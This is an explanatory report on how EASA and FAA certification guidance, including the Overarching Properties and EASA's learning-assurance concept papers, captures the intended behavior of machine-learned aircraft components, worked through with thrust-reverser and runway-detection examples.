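# How EASA and FAA Guidance Captures the Intended Behavior of Machine-Learned Aircraft Components

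## Requirements and intent in aviation certification

In aircraft certification, a public authority finds that an aircraft's design meets the applicable safety rules. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. For software and electronics, the developer writes down what the system is supposed to do, builds it, and then shows the authority that it does those things and does nothing else that is harmful.

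Machine learning leaves a gap in that record. A learned component is a part of a system whose behavior comes from training on data before use and stays fixed in service. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but nobody writes out the rules the component follows. EASA, the FAA and a joint committee of industry engineers have been working out what should take the place of those written rules. Understanding their answers requires knowing how the record works for ordinary software.

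### From a need to a line of code

The rules are short. Section 25.1309 of the US rules for large airplanes, for example, requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable, and the manufacturer has to work out how to show this. The FAA publishes advisory circulars that describe acceptable but non-mandatory ways to do so, and the circulars refer to standards written by industry committees. The standard for developing whole aircraft and their systems is SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), known as ARP4754B. Its companion for safety assessment is ARP4761A. The standard for software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011.

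Engineers divide the aircraft's requirements among its systems, and each system's requirements among its items. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* describes an item as a single hardware or software element. Under DO-178C, a software item has high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information.

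Validation checks whether the requirements are the right ones, and verification checks whether the finished product meets them. Both depend on traceability, the ability to link each requirement and piece of design to the requirement above it. QRA Corp's *Aerospace Requirements Guide and Checklist* explains that low-level requirements must trace to high-level requirements, which must trace to system requirements. An engineer can follow these links down to find requirements that nobody implemented, and up to find code that doesn't trace to any requirement.

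How much checking a piece of software gets depends on what would happen if it went wrong. The FAA defines a system safety assessment as a structured way to identify the risks in a system's design and show that the system meets its safety requirements (Federal Register, 2024). Analysts list the failure conditions and sort them into classes by severity. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's advisory circular on section 25.1309, sets a maximum probability for each class. The class also determines the design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E for how rigorous the evidence must be.

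| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin or extra crew workload | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
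| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

Failure probabilities suit parts that break or wear out, but not mistakes in requirements, which are present in every copy of the software from the first flight and have no natural rate per hour. The FAA classes such mistakes as errors rather than failures and addresses them through development assurance, which is planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The development assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorous that work must be. Analysts using ARP4761A assign a level to each function and to each item that carries it out, a procedure that now has its own appendix, according to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Introduction for Engineers and Managers*.

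For the most critical software, the tests must also achieve what DO-178C calls modified condition/decision coverage. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* explains that the tests must invoke every entry and exit point, drive every decision to each of its outcomes, and give each condition inside a decision each of its values. Developers derive these tests from the requirements, so if the tests leave some code unexecuted, either a test is missing or the code serves no requirement.

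### A thrust reverser, worked through

A thrust reverser turns an engine's exhaust forward. Its main purpose, according to the FAA's *Unwanted In-Flight Thrust Reversal of Turbojet Thrust Reversers* (2024), is to help slow the airplane on landing and when the crew abandons a takeoff, so it has to act quickly and produce a lot of force. The same qualities make it dangerous in flight. In 1991 reverse thrust at high speed and high engine power disrupted the airflow over the wing of a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and the crew lost control.

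Parts of the desired behavior are therefore in tension. The reverser should deploy promptly on the ground and stay shut in flight. One design measure the FAA lists is to block deployment in flight even when the crew commands it. Yet an undamaged reverser must also respond to any command the crew can be expected to give. If the airplane could not survive a reversal in flight, the manufacturer has to show that the event is extremely improbable, and software that could cause it would fall under DAL A.

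No sensor directly measures whether an aircraft is "on the ground", so engineers substitute signals that can be measured. MathWorks' *Validate Requirements by Analyzing Model Properties*, a worked example from the documentation of a commercial design tool, uses four such signals. The thrust reverser shall not deploy if the airspeed is above 150 knots, if the weight-on-wheels sensors show that the aircraft is in the air, if either thrust sensor reads positive, or if the landing-gear wheels are turning slower than a threshold. An engineer can test these conditions, for example by setting the airspeed to 151 knots, commanding deployment, and checking whether the reverser deploys.

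A low-level requirement must be even more specific. In the example, the aircraft is in the air when both weight-on-wheels sensors read false. The higher-level requirement does not cover the case where only one reads false, as might happen when an airplane touches down on one side first. The programmer needs a rule for this case, for example that the software shall withdraw permission to deploy whenever either sensor reads false. Engineers call such an addition a derived requirement, and they pass it to the safety analysts because it can do harm even when the requirements above it are correct. In an FAA example, a designer adds a feature that automatically closes a reverser that has opened without a command, but if a control valve has failed undetected, the same feature could command the reverser to open.

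The four MathWorks requirements are incomplete, though they look sensible. When MathWorks ran a proof tool on a model of the controller, it found that three of the four could be violated. In one counterexample, the reverser deploys while the airspeed is below the limit and is still deployed a moment later, when the airspeed is above it. ("Shall not deploy" could be read as forbidding only the start of deployment, which shows how much a short sentence leaves open.) The fix is to add a requirement that the reverser deploy only after a pause, with an intermediate state from which the controller can still cancel deployment. With that change, the proof succeeds.

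The proof does not establish that the design does what the stakeholders want. The original four requirements are all prohibitions, so a reverser that never deployed would satisfy all of them, and the FAA names a reverser's failure to respond to the pilots as a contributing factor in the 1978 crash of a Boeing 737 at Cranbrook. The pause also sacrifices some of the quickness that the reverser is there to provide. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the stakeholders want, and the model contains no information about that.

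Aircraft sometimes meet conditions in service that their designers missed. In May 2009, a British Airways Boeing 747 nearly stalled as it lifted off from Johannesburg at night. According to the flight-crew guidance *Thrust Reversers*, investigators traced the loss of lift to a design change that automatically retracted the slats, the lift-adding panels on the front of the wing, during normal use of the reversers on the ground. Nobody had intended the change to affect takeoff.

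### The Overarching Properties

In December 2015 the FAA sponsored a workshop whose purpose was to reduce the existing objectives for systems, software and hardware to a few general ones. The participants first called these "meta-objectives" and later the Overarching Properties. They presented three of them in public in September 2016, to reactions that ranged from "madder than a wet hen" to eager, as Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, recalls. Holloway, a NASA researcher, published the text that a working group had settled in April 2019. The properties are these:

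- Intent: measured against the desired behavior, the defined intended behavior is correct and leaves nothing out.
- Correctness: under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation does what its defined intended behavior calls for.
- Innocuity: whatever the implementation contains beyond what the defined intended behavior requires has no unacceptable impact.

Desired behavior is the stakeholders' needs and constraints, always including those from the safety assessment and from regulation. Defined intended behavior is the record of the desired behavior. Holloway describes the first as an intellectual understanding and the second as its physical representation. Foreseeable operating conditions are all the known conditions in which people use the system, both normal and abnormal, inside the system and outside it. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

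In the reverser example, requirements that listed four prohibitions but never required the reverser to deploy would fail Intent. Code that compared the airspeed with 510 knots instead of 150 would fail Correctness. Innocuity is included largely because engineers reuse parts, and a controller from an older aircraft may contain routines that the new aircraft does not need. A product can have one property and lack another, as when software perfectly meets the wrong requirements.

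The scheme is based on the claim that the three properties are sufficient, so any product that actually has all of them should be approved. Holloway admits that nobody has shown this conclusively. As evidence, he says that doubters have been challenged since 2016 to describe a product that has all three properties but should still be rejected, and that none had done so by 2019. He adds that nobody has proved the existing standards sufficient either. Those standards do, however, have a long safety record, which the properties do not yet have.

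The rest of the text governs how an applicant may show that a product possesses the properties. The applicant must first have, among other things, the defined intended behavior, the implementation, a list of failure conditions, the development assurance levels (DALs), and written records of the safety assessment and the foreseeable operating conditions. Of the constraints on the demonstration, the one that most directly concerns Intent requires the evidence that the defined intended behavior is correct and complete to be in proportion to the DAL, so a DAL A function needs a stronger case than a DAL D one. Developers who work through several tiers of requirements must also define how they will show that the tiers agree with one another, and then show it.

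There are also two assumptions, which an applicant only has to state. One is that the safety assessment is performed outside the scope of the properties. The other is that stakeholders have the knowledge to express the desired behavior. Intent depends on this second assumption because it compares a written record with the stakeholders' understanding of the behavior they want. If they lack that understanding, the record cannot be checked against it, however carefully it is written.

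Holloway defends the assumption by arguing that aviation has long inferred competence from successful adherence to its guidelines, and that the working group could convert the assumption into a constraint if it proved wrong. That seems fair for thrust reversers, though the knowledge took time to acquire. Earlier versions of the FAA's rule required an airplane to be able to recover from a thrust reversal in flight. The margin for recovery shrank as large airplanes moved to two engines with bigger fans, and experience in service showed that the old methods had not always produced robust designs.

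The working group avoided the words "requirements", "validation" and "verification". These words mean different things to different groups of engineers, and people who believe they already know a word tend to ignore the definition in front of them, a habit that researchers have documented among mathematics students. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, give the same reason for avoiding "specifications", and concede that this has only partly achieved the more careful reading they hoped for. The choice matters for learned components, even if it was made for other reasons, because the definition allows the record to take forms other than a collection of requirements, which Holloway treats as one typical form.

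### Arguments in place of checklists

The group spent most of 2017 and 2018 looking for criteria an evaluator could use to decide whether a product has the properties. It tried criteria for the product and criteria for the applicant's process. RESSAC, a European project, found deficiencies in both through case studies, and the group turned to explicit arguments.

Daw and Holloway explain why a checklist does not suit a new technology. Under a standard such as DO-178C, experts have already agreed on the objectives, and the applicant negotiates with the authority only over the activities that will meet them. A new technology has no agreed objectives, so the applicant must also propose them and show why meeting them would be enough.

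*An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) sets out the form of an argument of this kind. It has a conclusion that the audience should come to believe, premises that the audience already believes, and reasoning that connects them. Bindings tie each term to a real document or object. Defeaters are statements that might stop the audience from believing the conclusion. A reviewer checks whether the argument has the proper form, whether its premises and reasoning are acceptable, and whether together they justify believing the conclusion with the degree of confidence required.

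Wasson and Holloway's running example is a hypothetical machine-learned subsystem that chooses avoidance maneuvers for an unmanned aircraft. In their argument, the subsystem possesses Intent because its defined intended behavior is correct with respect to its desired behavior and is also complete. These two premises are the two parts of the definition of Intent. Wasson and Holloway present the argument as a first step whose premises need their own arguments, and they do not yet claim that it is worthy of belief. At this step, the binding for "defined intended behavior" refers only to the 2019 definition and does not name the file or document that contains the intentions for this subsystem.

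*Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, by Daw, Beecher and colleagues, describes an industrial case in which an unmanned aircraft avoids collisions using a physics model of its own motion, run on board in real time. Low-level requirements would not have captured what the model must do, because its intermediate values don't matter. The engineers instead used a larger, slower model on the ground as the reference. For the same inputs, the on-board model's outputs had to match the reference within the accuracy that the control system needed. Ordinary requirements covered robustness, memory and timing.

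The whole argument for Intent then depends on the reference model being highly accurate. Daw and colleagues anticipate that an evaluator may doubt this, and they support it by calibrating the model with test data from the real vehicle. Their argument is a useful precedent because much of the recorded intention is an executable model with a tolerance around it. They propose using such arguments only for components to which DO-178C is poorly suited. The applicant would submit a planned argument at the start, the authority would respond with rebuttals, and the two would repeat this until they agreed.

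The Overarching Properties remain an optional path alongside the existing standards, and Holloway's document is explicitly not official guidance. Daw and colleagues hoped that the FAA would recognize the properties in an advisory circular, and the agency has since drawn on them in its work on AI. Daw and Holloway list fourteen case studies, five of them on learned components, as proof that the properties are practical. A case study can show that engineers can write an argument that a system has the properties, and where that argument fails, but it is weaker evidence that an authority would accept the argument.

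### What training leaves unwritten

Most learned components proposed for safety-critical use come from supervised learning, in which engineers supply example inputs paired with the right answers. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It passes an input, such as the pixels of an image, through layers of simple arithmetic units to produce an output. Before training, the engineers choose the settings that control it, called hyperparameters, and the parameters start at some base value.

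Training then runs the examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the paired answer, and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that shrinks the error. Write $f_\theta$ for the network with parameters $\theta$, $(x_i, y_i)$ for the examples, and $\ell$ for the measure of error. The procedure searches for parameters that make the average error small:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

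After many repetitions, the engineers stop training, freeze the parameters and install the network. The sum includes only the $N$ examples, so the network's behavior on any other input is a by-product of fitting them. Engineers estimate how well the network generalizes by testing it on examples they held back. Goodloe observes that this supports a statistical argument at best.

Engineers sometimes train a network to replace conventional software that works but uses too much computing power, as in Goodloe's example of fuel management. They already know how to specify the behavior they want. The more compelling use is for tasks such as perception, where they don't. Goodloe describes a usable specification in terms of two conditions, $\psi$ and $\varphi$. If $\psi$ holds and the system runs, it ends in a state where $\varphi$ holds. For the reverser, $\psi$ might be that the airspeed is above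 150 knots and $\varphi$ that the reverser is shut. Nobody knows how to write a $\varphi$ that picks out pictures of hummingbirds, but it is easy to collect ten thousand such pictures.

Some properties of a perception network can be stated exactly. The best known is local robustness, which holds at an input $x_0$ if no change to the input smaller than some $\delta$ alters the network's answer. Engineers can check it with automatic tools, and Goodloe thinks it has drawn so much research partly because so few other properties can be stated exactly. But local robustness captures little of the intended behavior, since a network that consistently labels a cardinal as a hummingbird is still robust.

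The familiar checks are also less effective for neural networks. An engineer cannot trace each of a network's millions of parameters to a requirement, so traceability stops short of the implementation. Coverage is a weak check because a network has little branching, and tests that activate every unit are easy to construct but reveal little.

The upper part of the requirements chain still works for a learned component. Someone can write that the component shall locate the runway in a camera image, and safety analysts can assign it a DAL. But the low-level requirements are missing, and the examples take their place. Goodloe asks what, other than a large set of examples, would constitute a specification for such a system. In the language of the Overarching Properties, the question is what counts as the component's defined intended behavior. The few sentences at the top of the chain leave out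 most of what the component will do, while using the data as the definition would make its errors and gaps part of the intention. A reference model like the one in the collision-avoidance case would serve where one exists.

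## EASA's concept papers and learning assurance

EASA has developers record the intended behavior of a learned component in several places: requirements for the component, a description of the conditions in which it has to work, requirements for the data, and the correct answers that people attach to the examples. EASA calls this work learning assurance, which is development assurance applied to the errors that can arise in a learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with inputs that were not in its training data.

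### Two studies and two concept papers

The approach grew out of a partnership between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft. Their first study, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), examined a system that guides a pilot to a runway and laid out a W-shaped development process for learned components. A second study covered the later steps of that process, using Daedalean's system for spotting other aircraft as its example. It took ten months and ended on May 18, 2021, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*. Alcock (2021), in *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance*, reports that it addressed putting a trained network into an aircraft's hardware and software, the safety assessment, and explainability, the ability to give people usable information about how a component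 produces its results.

By then EASA had released a draft of its guidance for comment, and Aviation Today's *Second EASA Joint Report Explains Key Elements* (2021) notes that the draft already used some of the second study's findings. EASA published the final version in December 2021 as Issue 01 of its concept paper on machine learning. Issue 02 followed in March 2024, with 283 pages compared with 174 in Issue 01. The process developed around two vision products from one company, which may be why so many of its examples involve cameras.

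Neither paper is law, and an applicant who meets every objective has no guarantee of approval. EASA introduced Issue 01 as a first set of usable objectives, not "definitive or detailed guidance", and repeated the phrase in Issue 02. The objectives can still matter in a particular project, because EASA may refer to them in a certification review item, a document that records how an applicant will deal with a point the existing rules leave open. For aircraft designs, EASA regards the existing safety rules, including the European counterpart of section 25.1309, as still valid for learned components, but it lacks an accepted means of showing compliance with them. It left formal rulemaking to a later phase, which produced a proposal in 2025.

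EASA sorts applications into three levels. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions itself, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority. Issue 01 covers Level 1, and EASA (2024) presented Issue 02 as refining that guidance and extending it to Level 2.

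EASA wrote Issue 01 for supervised learning. Issue 02 covers supervised learning in more depth and adds a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, in which the algorithm looks for structure in unlabeled examples. EASA leaves language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to a later issue. It also excludes components that keep learning in service.

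Issue 02 limits how critical a learned component may be. For now, EASA will not accept components trained by supervised learning at DAL A or B, and it will accept those trained by unsupervised learning only at DAL D. EASA says this is because there is little operational experience and nobody yet has a method of showing compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. An annex works through the example of Daedalean's landing system, which EASA assumes could contribute to failure conditions up to hazardous. Those conditions ordinarily call for DAL B, so EASA would not initially accept the system's network unless independent equipment elsewhere in the aircraft justified a lower level for it.

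### Requirements and the operational design domain

Engineers often draw the ordinary development process as a V, with requirements running down the left side, the finished parts at the bottom, and tests against each level of requirements running up the right. EASA's process is drawn as a W because it goes down and up twice. In the first V, developers train a model and check it on their own computers. In the second, they produce and check the version that will run on the aircraft. Existing standards, such as ARP4754B, still cover the top of the W. Only the steps below that, which involve data and training, need new methods.

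The landing system illustrates each step. It serves light aircraft landing on hard-surface runways by day in good visibility, and its only external sensor is a camera on the nose. The system finds runways in the camera image, and the pilot selects one. During the final descent, the system displays how far the airplane is from the correct glide path, vertically and sideways. Conventional software performs most of the system's functions. The neural network detects where the runway is in an image and computes the runway's geometry from a cropped image.

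Before anyone writes requirements for the network, EASA asks for a description of how people will use the whole system. The description includes the operational domain (OD), the conditions under which the system should work. Aircraft designers have always recorded such conditions, but EASA believes they have not done so formally enough for machine learning.

Next, under Objective DA-02, the applicant should capture at least the safety, information security, functional, operational and interface requirements for the "AI/ML constituent", along with any other non-functional requirements. EASA uses "constituent" to mean a learned component together with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. The operational requirements include detecting inputs unlike any in the training data. For the landing system, the functional requirements would include the two functions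 above. These define the network's purpose, but the network cannot learn from them what a runway looks like.

Objective DA-03 introduces the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions and ranges of input within which the learned component should work. It tells the applicant to "define the set of parameters pertaining to the AI/ML constituent ODD" and to trace each one to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one. The annex lists these for the landing system:

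| Domain | Parameters |
|---|---|
| OD, for the whole system | Altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to runway, time of day, weather |
| Added in the ODD, for the camera | Brightness, contrast |

The annex gives no numerical ranges for these parameters and refers to a 2022 FAA report on the same system for details. A finished ODD would need them. For lateral deviation, it might give a range in meters that probably widens with distance from the runway, since EASA lets the range for one parameter depend on the value of another. Weather is harder to specify because parts of it need a definition in words. The developer also has to define what counts as normal data, as a rare or extreme case, and as a case that cannot occur.

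The ODD need not match the OD. EASA allows a narrower ODD, for example with tighter weather limits, when the model does not perform well enough over the full OD. In exceptional cases, it allows a wider ODD when the additional data improve the model. Developers work out the ODD in several rounds and may stop once the model reaches the required performance.

This flexibility is sensible engineering, but it means the ODD records partly what the stakeholders need and partly what the network turned out to be able to do. Suppose the stakeholders wanted guidance in light haze and the network could not provide it. Removing haze from the ODD would make the record of the component accurate, but the need would remain, and someone would have to meet it with other equipment or persuade the stakeholders to give it up. The trace from the ODD to the OD would reveal such a gap.

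In Objective DA-07, EASA then asks the applicant to "validate each of the requirements" captured so far, along with the component's architecture. For the ODD, it expects experts in the aircraft system and in the learned component to review whether the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies are correct and complete. Correctness and completeness also make up Intent in the Overarching Properties, so this review is the closest the concept paper comes to checking Intent. The review relies on the reviewers' knowledge, just as Holloway's scheme relies on stakeholders who can express what they want.

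Some requirements do not trace to a higher-level requirement. For example, a limit on image brightness has no counterpart among the landing system's OD parameters. EASA treats such requirements much as DO-178C treats derived requirements in ordinary software. Under Objective DA-08, the applicant should "document evidence that all derived requirements" have been passed back to the system level, including the safety assessment. Objective DA-09 adds evidence that these requirements have been validated and their effect on safety determined. If a low sun can push the image past the brightness limit during an approach, for instance, the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft need to know that guidance may be lost at that moment.

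EASA expects derived requirements to come from the ODD, the data requirements, and the choices that govern training. In ordinary software, most requirements trace to higher-level ones, and derived requirements are additions to that set. For a learned component, they could make up a large share of the requirements the developer writes.

### Data and labels

Data quality requirements are written requirements that the training and test data must meet. Objective DA-04 tells the applicant to capture them "for all data required for training, testing, and verification". They cover, among other things:

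- whether the data are relevant to the intended use, complete and representative
- where the data came from, and what has happened to them since
- their format, accuracy and resolution
- how people annotate them
- how independent the training, validation and test sets are of one another

The list starts from ED-76A, a European standard for aeronautical data such as navigation databases. Accuracy has a plain meaning in a navigation database because a surveyor can measure where a runway is. The person who labels training images plays the surveyor's role for that data.

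For data management, the applicant first identifies sources and collects data that fit the ODD, and may fill gaps with altered copies of real images or with synthetic ones. EASA then expects people or tools to label every example according to annotation requirements that the applicant creates, refines and reviews. In the landing system, labeling means marking the four corners of the runway in every image. Several people label and check independently, and reviewers inspect the results using ISO 2859-1, a standard for sampling batches of goods, and compare them with other sources of data.

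That short instruction contains much of the network's intended behavior. But the annex does not specify where an annotator should put a corner that is hidden from view, or whether the runway ends at its painted threshold or at the edge of the pavement when the two differ. Annotators will decide these cases themselves, and the network will learn whatever they choose.

The applicant then cleans the data and divides them into three sets. The developer uses the training set to adjust the parameters, the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and the test set to measure the final result. For safety-related uses, no example in the test set may appear in the other two. The landing system's developers also divided the data by runway and by landing, so that the test set had to include runways the network had not been trained on. Separate groups prepared the test set and the other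 data, and nobody annotated the test set until the test phase.

EASA prefers a test set of real data, with synthetic data only where necessary. It makes an exception for a network that imitates an existing high-fidelity model. The network's test data may then come entirely from that model. In that case, the developer can compute the right answer for any input without an annotator.

Completeness and representativeness are the hardest qualities to check. A data set is complete if it covers all the conditions in the ODD, and representative if it contains them in the same proportions as in service. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the range of each ODD parameter into intervals to form a grid, then counting the examples in each cell.

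The landing system has eight listed parameters. With ten intervals for each, the grid would have $10^8$, or 100 million, cells, far more than anyone could fill with real landings. A developer could merge cells or rule out impossible ones, but the number grows exponentially with each added parameter. When it comes to confirming that testing is complete, under Objective LM-16, EASA asks for performance results that cover all pairs of ODD parameters. That is a much smaller task:

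$$\binom{8}{2} \times 10^2 = 28 \times 100 = 2{,}800 \text{ cells}$$

Testing every pair of conditions requires fewer tests than testing every combination, but it could miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as a low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach.

To check that data is representative, EASA suggests standard statistical tests on simple quantities like altitude or average brightness. It warns that these tests may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. One alternative is a discriminator, a second program that estimates how likely a dataset is to come from the intended distribution. The developer can test without labels whether it scores high on data from that distribution and low on other data, as it should. The landing system's developers used one. EASA still describes getting reliable information about how often things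 happen within the ODD as one of the major difficulties, and it expects most assessments to need extensive expert judgment.

Traceability also means something different for data than it does under DO-178C, where it means a link to a requirement. The applicant must be able to follow each data set back to its source and reproduce every step in between. This establishes where an image came from and how it has changed, but it doesn't link the image to a requirement.

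### From training to the aircraft

Under Objective LM-02, the applicant records several choices before training, including the type of model, the learning algorithm, the acceptable levels of robustness, and the measure of error that training will reduce. The measure of error also captures part of the intended behavior, because it determines which mistakes count most. If it penalizes errors in locating the near and far corners of a runway equally, training will give them equal weight, even if a pilot would consider one more serious. EASA asks the applicant to explain how the measure relates to the performance the system needs.

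The developer trains the model, checks it on the validation set, and repeats this until it performs well enough. The developer then evaluates the model on the test set. If the developer changes the data or the training because of the result, that test set may no longer give an independent check, and the developer may need a new one.

To verify the trained model, the applicant gathers several kinds of evidence, including its performance on the test data (LM-09) and the results of testing it against its written requirements (LM-10). For the landing system, these requirements limit how large the errors may be, and how often they may occur, over sequences of images. An ordinary requirement specifies what the software shall do each time, but here the correct output for any particular image is specified only by its label.

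Further tests examine the stability of the model's output under small disturbances such as sensor noise (LM-12) and the model's robustness in adverse conditions such as snow or fog (LM-13). Robustness tests should also include inputs from outside the expected distribution and inputs that no requirement mentions but that could upset the model. Objective LM-04 calls for a guaranteed limit on how much worse the model can perform in service than in development. EASA concedes that for large neural networks the available limits are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data.

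Next, the developer turns the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft. This means removing the parts used only for training, fixing the parameters as constants, and converting the model to a format the aircraft's computer can run. From here on, existing software guidance applies, including the European equivalent of DO-178C, though EASA expects to need new guidance for graphics processors and similar chips.

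At this step the intended behavior becomes simple to state, because the version on the aircraft should give the same outputs as the trained model, within set tolerances. Daw and colleagues used the same kind of requirement for their collision-avoidance software, but their reference model expressed known physics. Here the reference is the trained model, so a perfect copy also reproduces that model's mistakes.

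The applicant repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted model, and also tests it on the target hardware with realistic connections to the sensors. The developers of the landing system ran its flight tests on uncertified commercial hardware instead of the target hardware because they lacked time.

The applicant then rechecks, under Objective DM-08, whether the ODD was right, whether the data met their requirements, and whether the test set covered the whole ODD. EASA says this step supports confidence that the component has no unintended behavior, which falls under Innocuity in the Overarching Properties. The landing system's developers examined which parts of an image most influenced the network's output. This kind of analysis can show, for example, that a network relies on objects beside the runway instead of the runway itself. The applicant then returns to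 the requirements at the top of the W under Objective DA-10: "Each of the captured AI/ML constituent requirements should be verified."

EASA advises applicants who cannot fully meet the learning assurance and explainability objectives to consider adding a separate layer of protection. The landing system already has a simple safeguard that switches off its outputs when an input looks unfamiliar or the estimated uncertainty is high. The pilot then lands without its help.

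### Where the intended behavior is recorded

By the end of the process, four records contain most of what the developer has decided about the component's behavior.

| Record | What it settles | In the landing system | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written functional requirements (DA-02) | The task and how well the component must do it | Compute the runway's geometry, with limits on error | Expert review, then tests |
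| ODD (DA-03) | The inputs for which the component must work | Eight parameters, from altitude to contrast | Expert review, repeated after testing |
| Data quality requirements (DA-04) | Which examples are good enough to learn and test from | Rules for annotation and for independent test data | Expert review |
| Labels (DM-02-SL) | The right answer for each example | Four corner positions in each image | Comparison with the data quality requirements |

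Only the labels specify the intended output for a particular input, such as where the corners are in a given picture. The other three records define the task, where it applies, and what makes an example acceptable.

Under Objective DA-07, experts validate the requirements by asking whether they are the right ones, but reviewers verify the labels by checking them against the data quality requirements, including the annotation rules. If a rule tells annotators to mark the edge of the pavement when pilots need the painted threshold, every label may follow the rule and still be wrong for the purpose. Catching this error depends on how carefully the experts read the annotation rules when they validate the data quality requirements. For a learned component, the annotation rules therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as the functional requirements, although they take up little of the concept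 paper.

The annex is a weak test of this part of the scheme. EASA acknowledges that the two underlying reports did not explicitly capture the complete requirements that DA-02, DA-04 and DA-05 call for (the last concerns how the software prepares data for the model). It adds that these requirements would be central to a real assessment and appear implicitly in the reports' analysis. The example therefore shows in some detail how to gather images, label them and test a network, but gives much less detail on how to write down what the network should do and establish that the account is complete.

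The record contains even less when an applicant buys a model that someone else has trained. EASA then requires data management only for a test set, drops the objective on recording the choices behind the training, and accepts the supplier's documentation, if it is good enough, in place of much of the evidence about training. The applicant must also identify functions of the model that the aircraft will not use and prepare to deactivate them. The applicant's own record of intended behavior then consists of the written requirements, the ODD and the labeled test data. The test labels can be used to check whether the model behaves as intended, but they were not used to train it.

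### What MLEAP found about measuring data

In Issue 02, EASA left the question of how to measure completeness and representativeness largely to a two-year research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). The EU's Horizon Europe program funded the project, and EASA managed the contract. The French national testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect, and Numalis, a company that makes software for checking AI systems, did the research. The results, published in May 2024, are the contractors' opinions and do not bind EASA.

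*MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, describes three aviation use cases. In the first, a speech recognition system transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions and should get no more than about 10% of the words wrong, whatever the accent, speed or background noise. The second system looks for dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. A network has to reproduce the contents of its existing lookup tables.

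The full report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), defines intended behavior as the function or task that the application has to perform. The consortium connects this definition to data by treating the operating parameters as the first model of the intended behavior, because they determine what information goes into the data set. The developer needs more data when there are more parameters, when their ranges are wider, or when the input is unstructured, such as sound or images. Developers must also recheck the data set's completeness after every transformation, since removing or combining features can discard information that matters in operation.

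The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, reviewed over 80 publications and tools, and selected methods to try. It tested them first on small data sets, then on larger ones whose contents it knew well, and finally on the aviation cases. The methods fall roughly into two groups.

Some methods use only the data. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the examples differ most and uses them to plot the set in two dimensions, where gaps may indicate missing cases and dense clusters may indicate too many similar ones. Graph-based analysis traces combinations of features through the data and shows which are common and which are rare. Entropy-based analysis measures how complex the examples are, to find regions so complex that the set probably contains too few examples of them. In a risk-based approach, the consortium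 tabulated how the data were distributed by distance, angle and speed for collision avoidance, and by the speaker's gender and role (pilot or controller) for speech.

Other methods use a trained network to assess the data. Neuron coverage, modeled on code coverage in software testing, records how much of the network a set of examples activates. Feature space characterization examines where examples lie relative to the boundaries between the network's classes, and whether each class has an equal share of the data. The MLEAP Consortium points out that equal shares can help a network learn rare cases but misrepresent how often those cases occur in service. These methods also describe the data as one particular network has learned them, so gaps in what that network has learned can affect the result.

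The tests gave usable information about images and tables of numbers, but analyzing numerical representations of speech recordings gave nothing helpful. Galibert and colleagues call the results encouraging overall and dismissed few of the methods. However, no method was good enough to use alone. None could isolate even some of the factors that affect completeness and representativeness, the information they gave remained "fuzzy", and experts had to interpret the results of each carefully. The team considers classification systems reasonably well covered and transcription much less so.

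The project's later steps also had mixed results. Limits on the loss of performance in service were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Two attempts to correct for unbalanced data in the collision avoidance case did not clearly improve how well the network generalized. Most stability and robustness properties that can currently be verified hold only near particular inputs.

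In Issue 02, EASA expected the project's final results to supply further ways of showing that data are complete and representative, along with criteria for when to use each. The consortium provided a grid for choosing between methods, but it says the grid is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. An applicant can therefore write a requirement that the data be complete and representative, and can gather evidence for it, but cannot yet point to an accepted measurement that shows the requirement has been met.

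Covering rare cases can conflict with reflecting normal operations. If one approach in a thousand meets standing water on the runway, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten that show it, which may be too few to learn from. Adding more such images improves coverage of that case but makes the set less representative. Galibert and colleagues want the ODD to set out the balance in advance so that a developer can justify it. The trained network's errors would then show where the data need more work.

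The deeper obstacle is that an objective estimate requires knowing everything that can happen and how often, which nobody knows for most tasks. If they did, they could write much of it down as requirements. Of the three use cases, only ACAS Xu comes close to providing that knowledge, because its lookup tables already contain the right answer for every combination of inputs they list.

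## The FAA's 2024 roadmap

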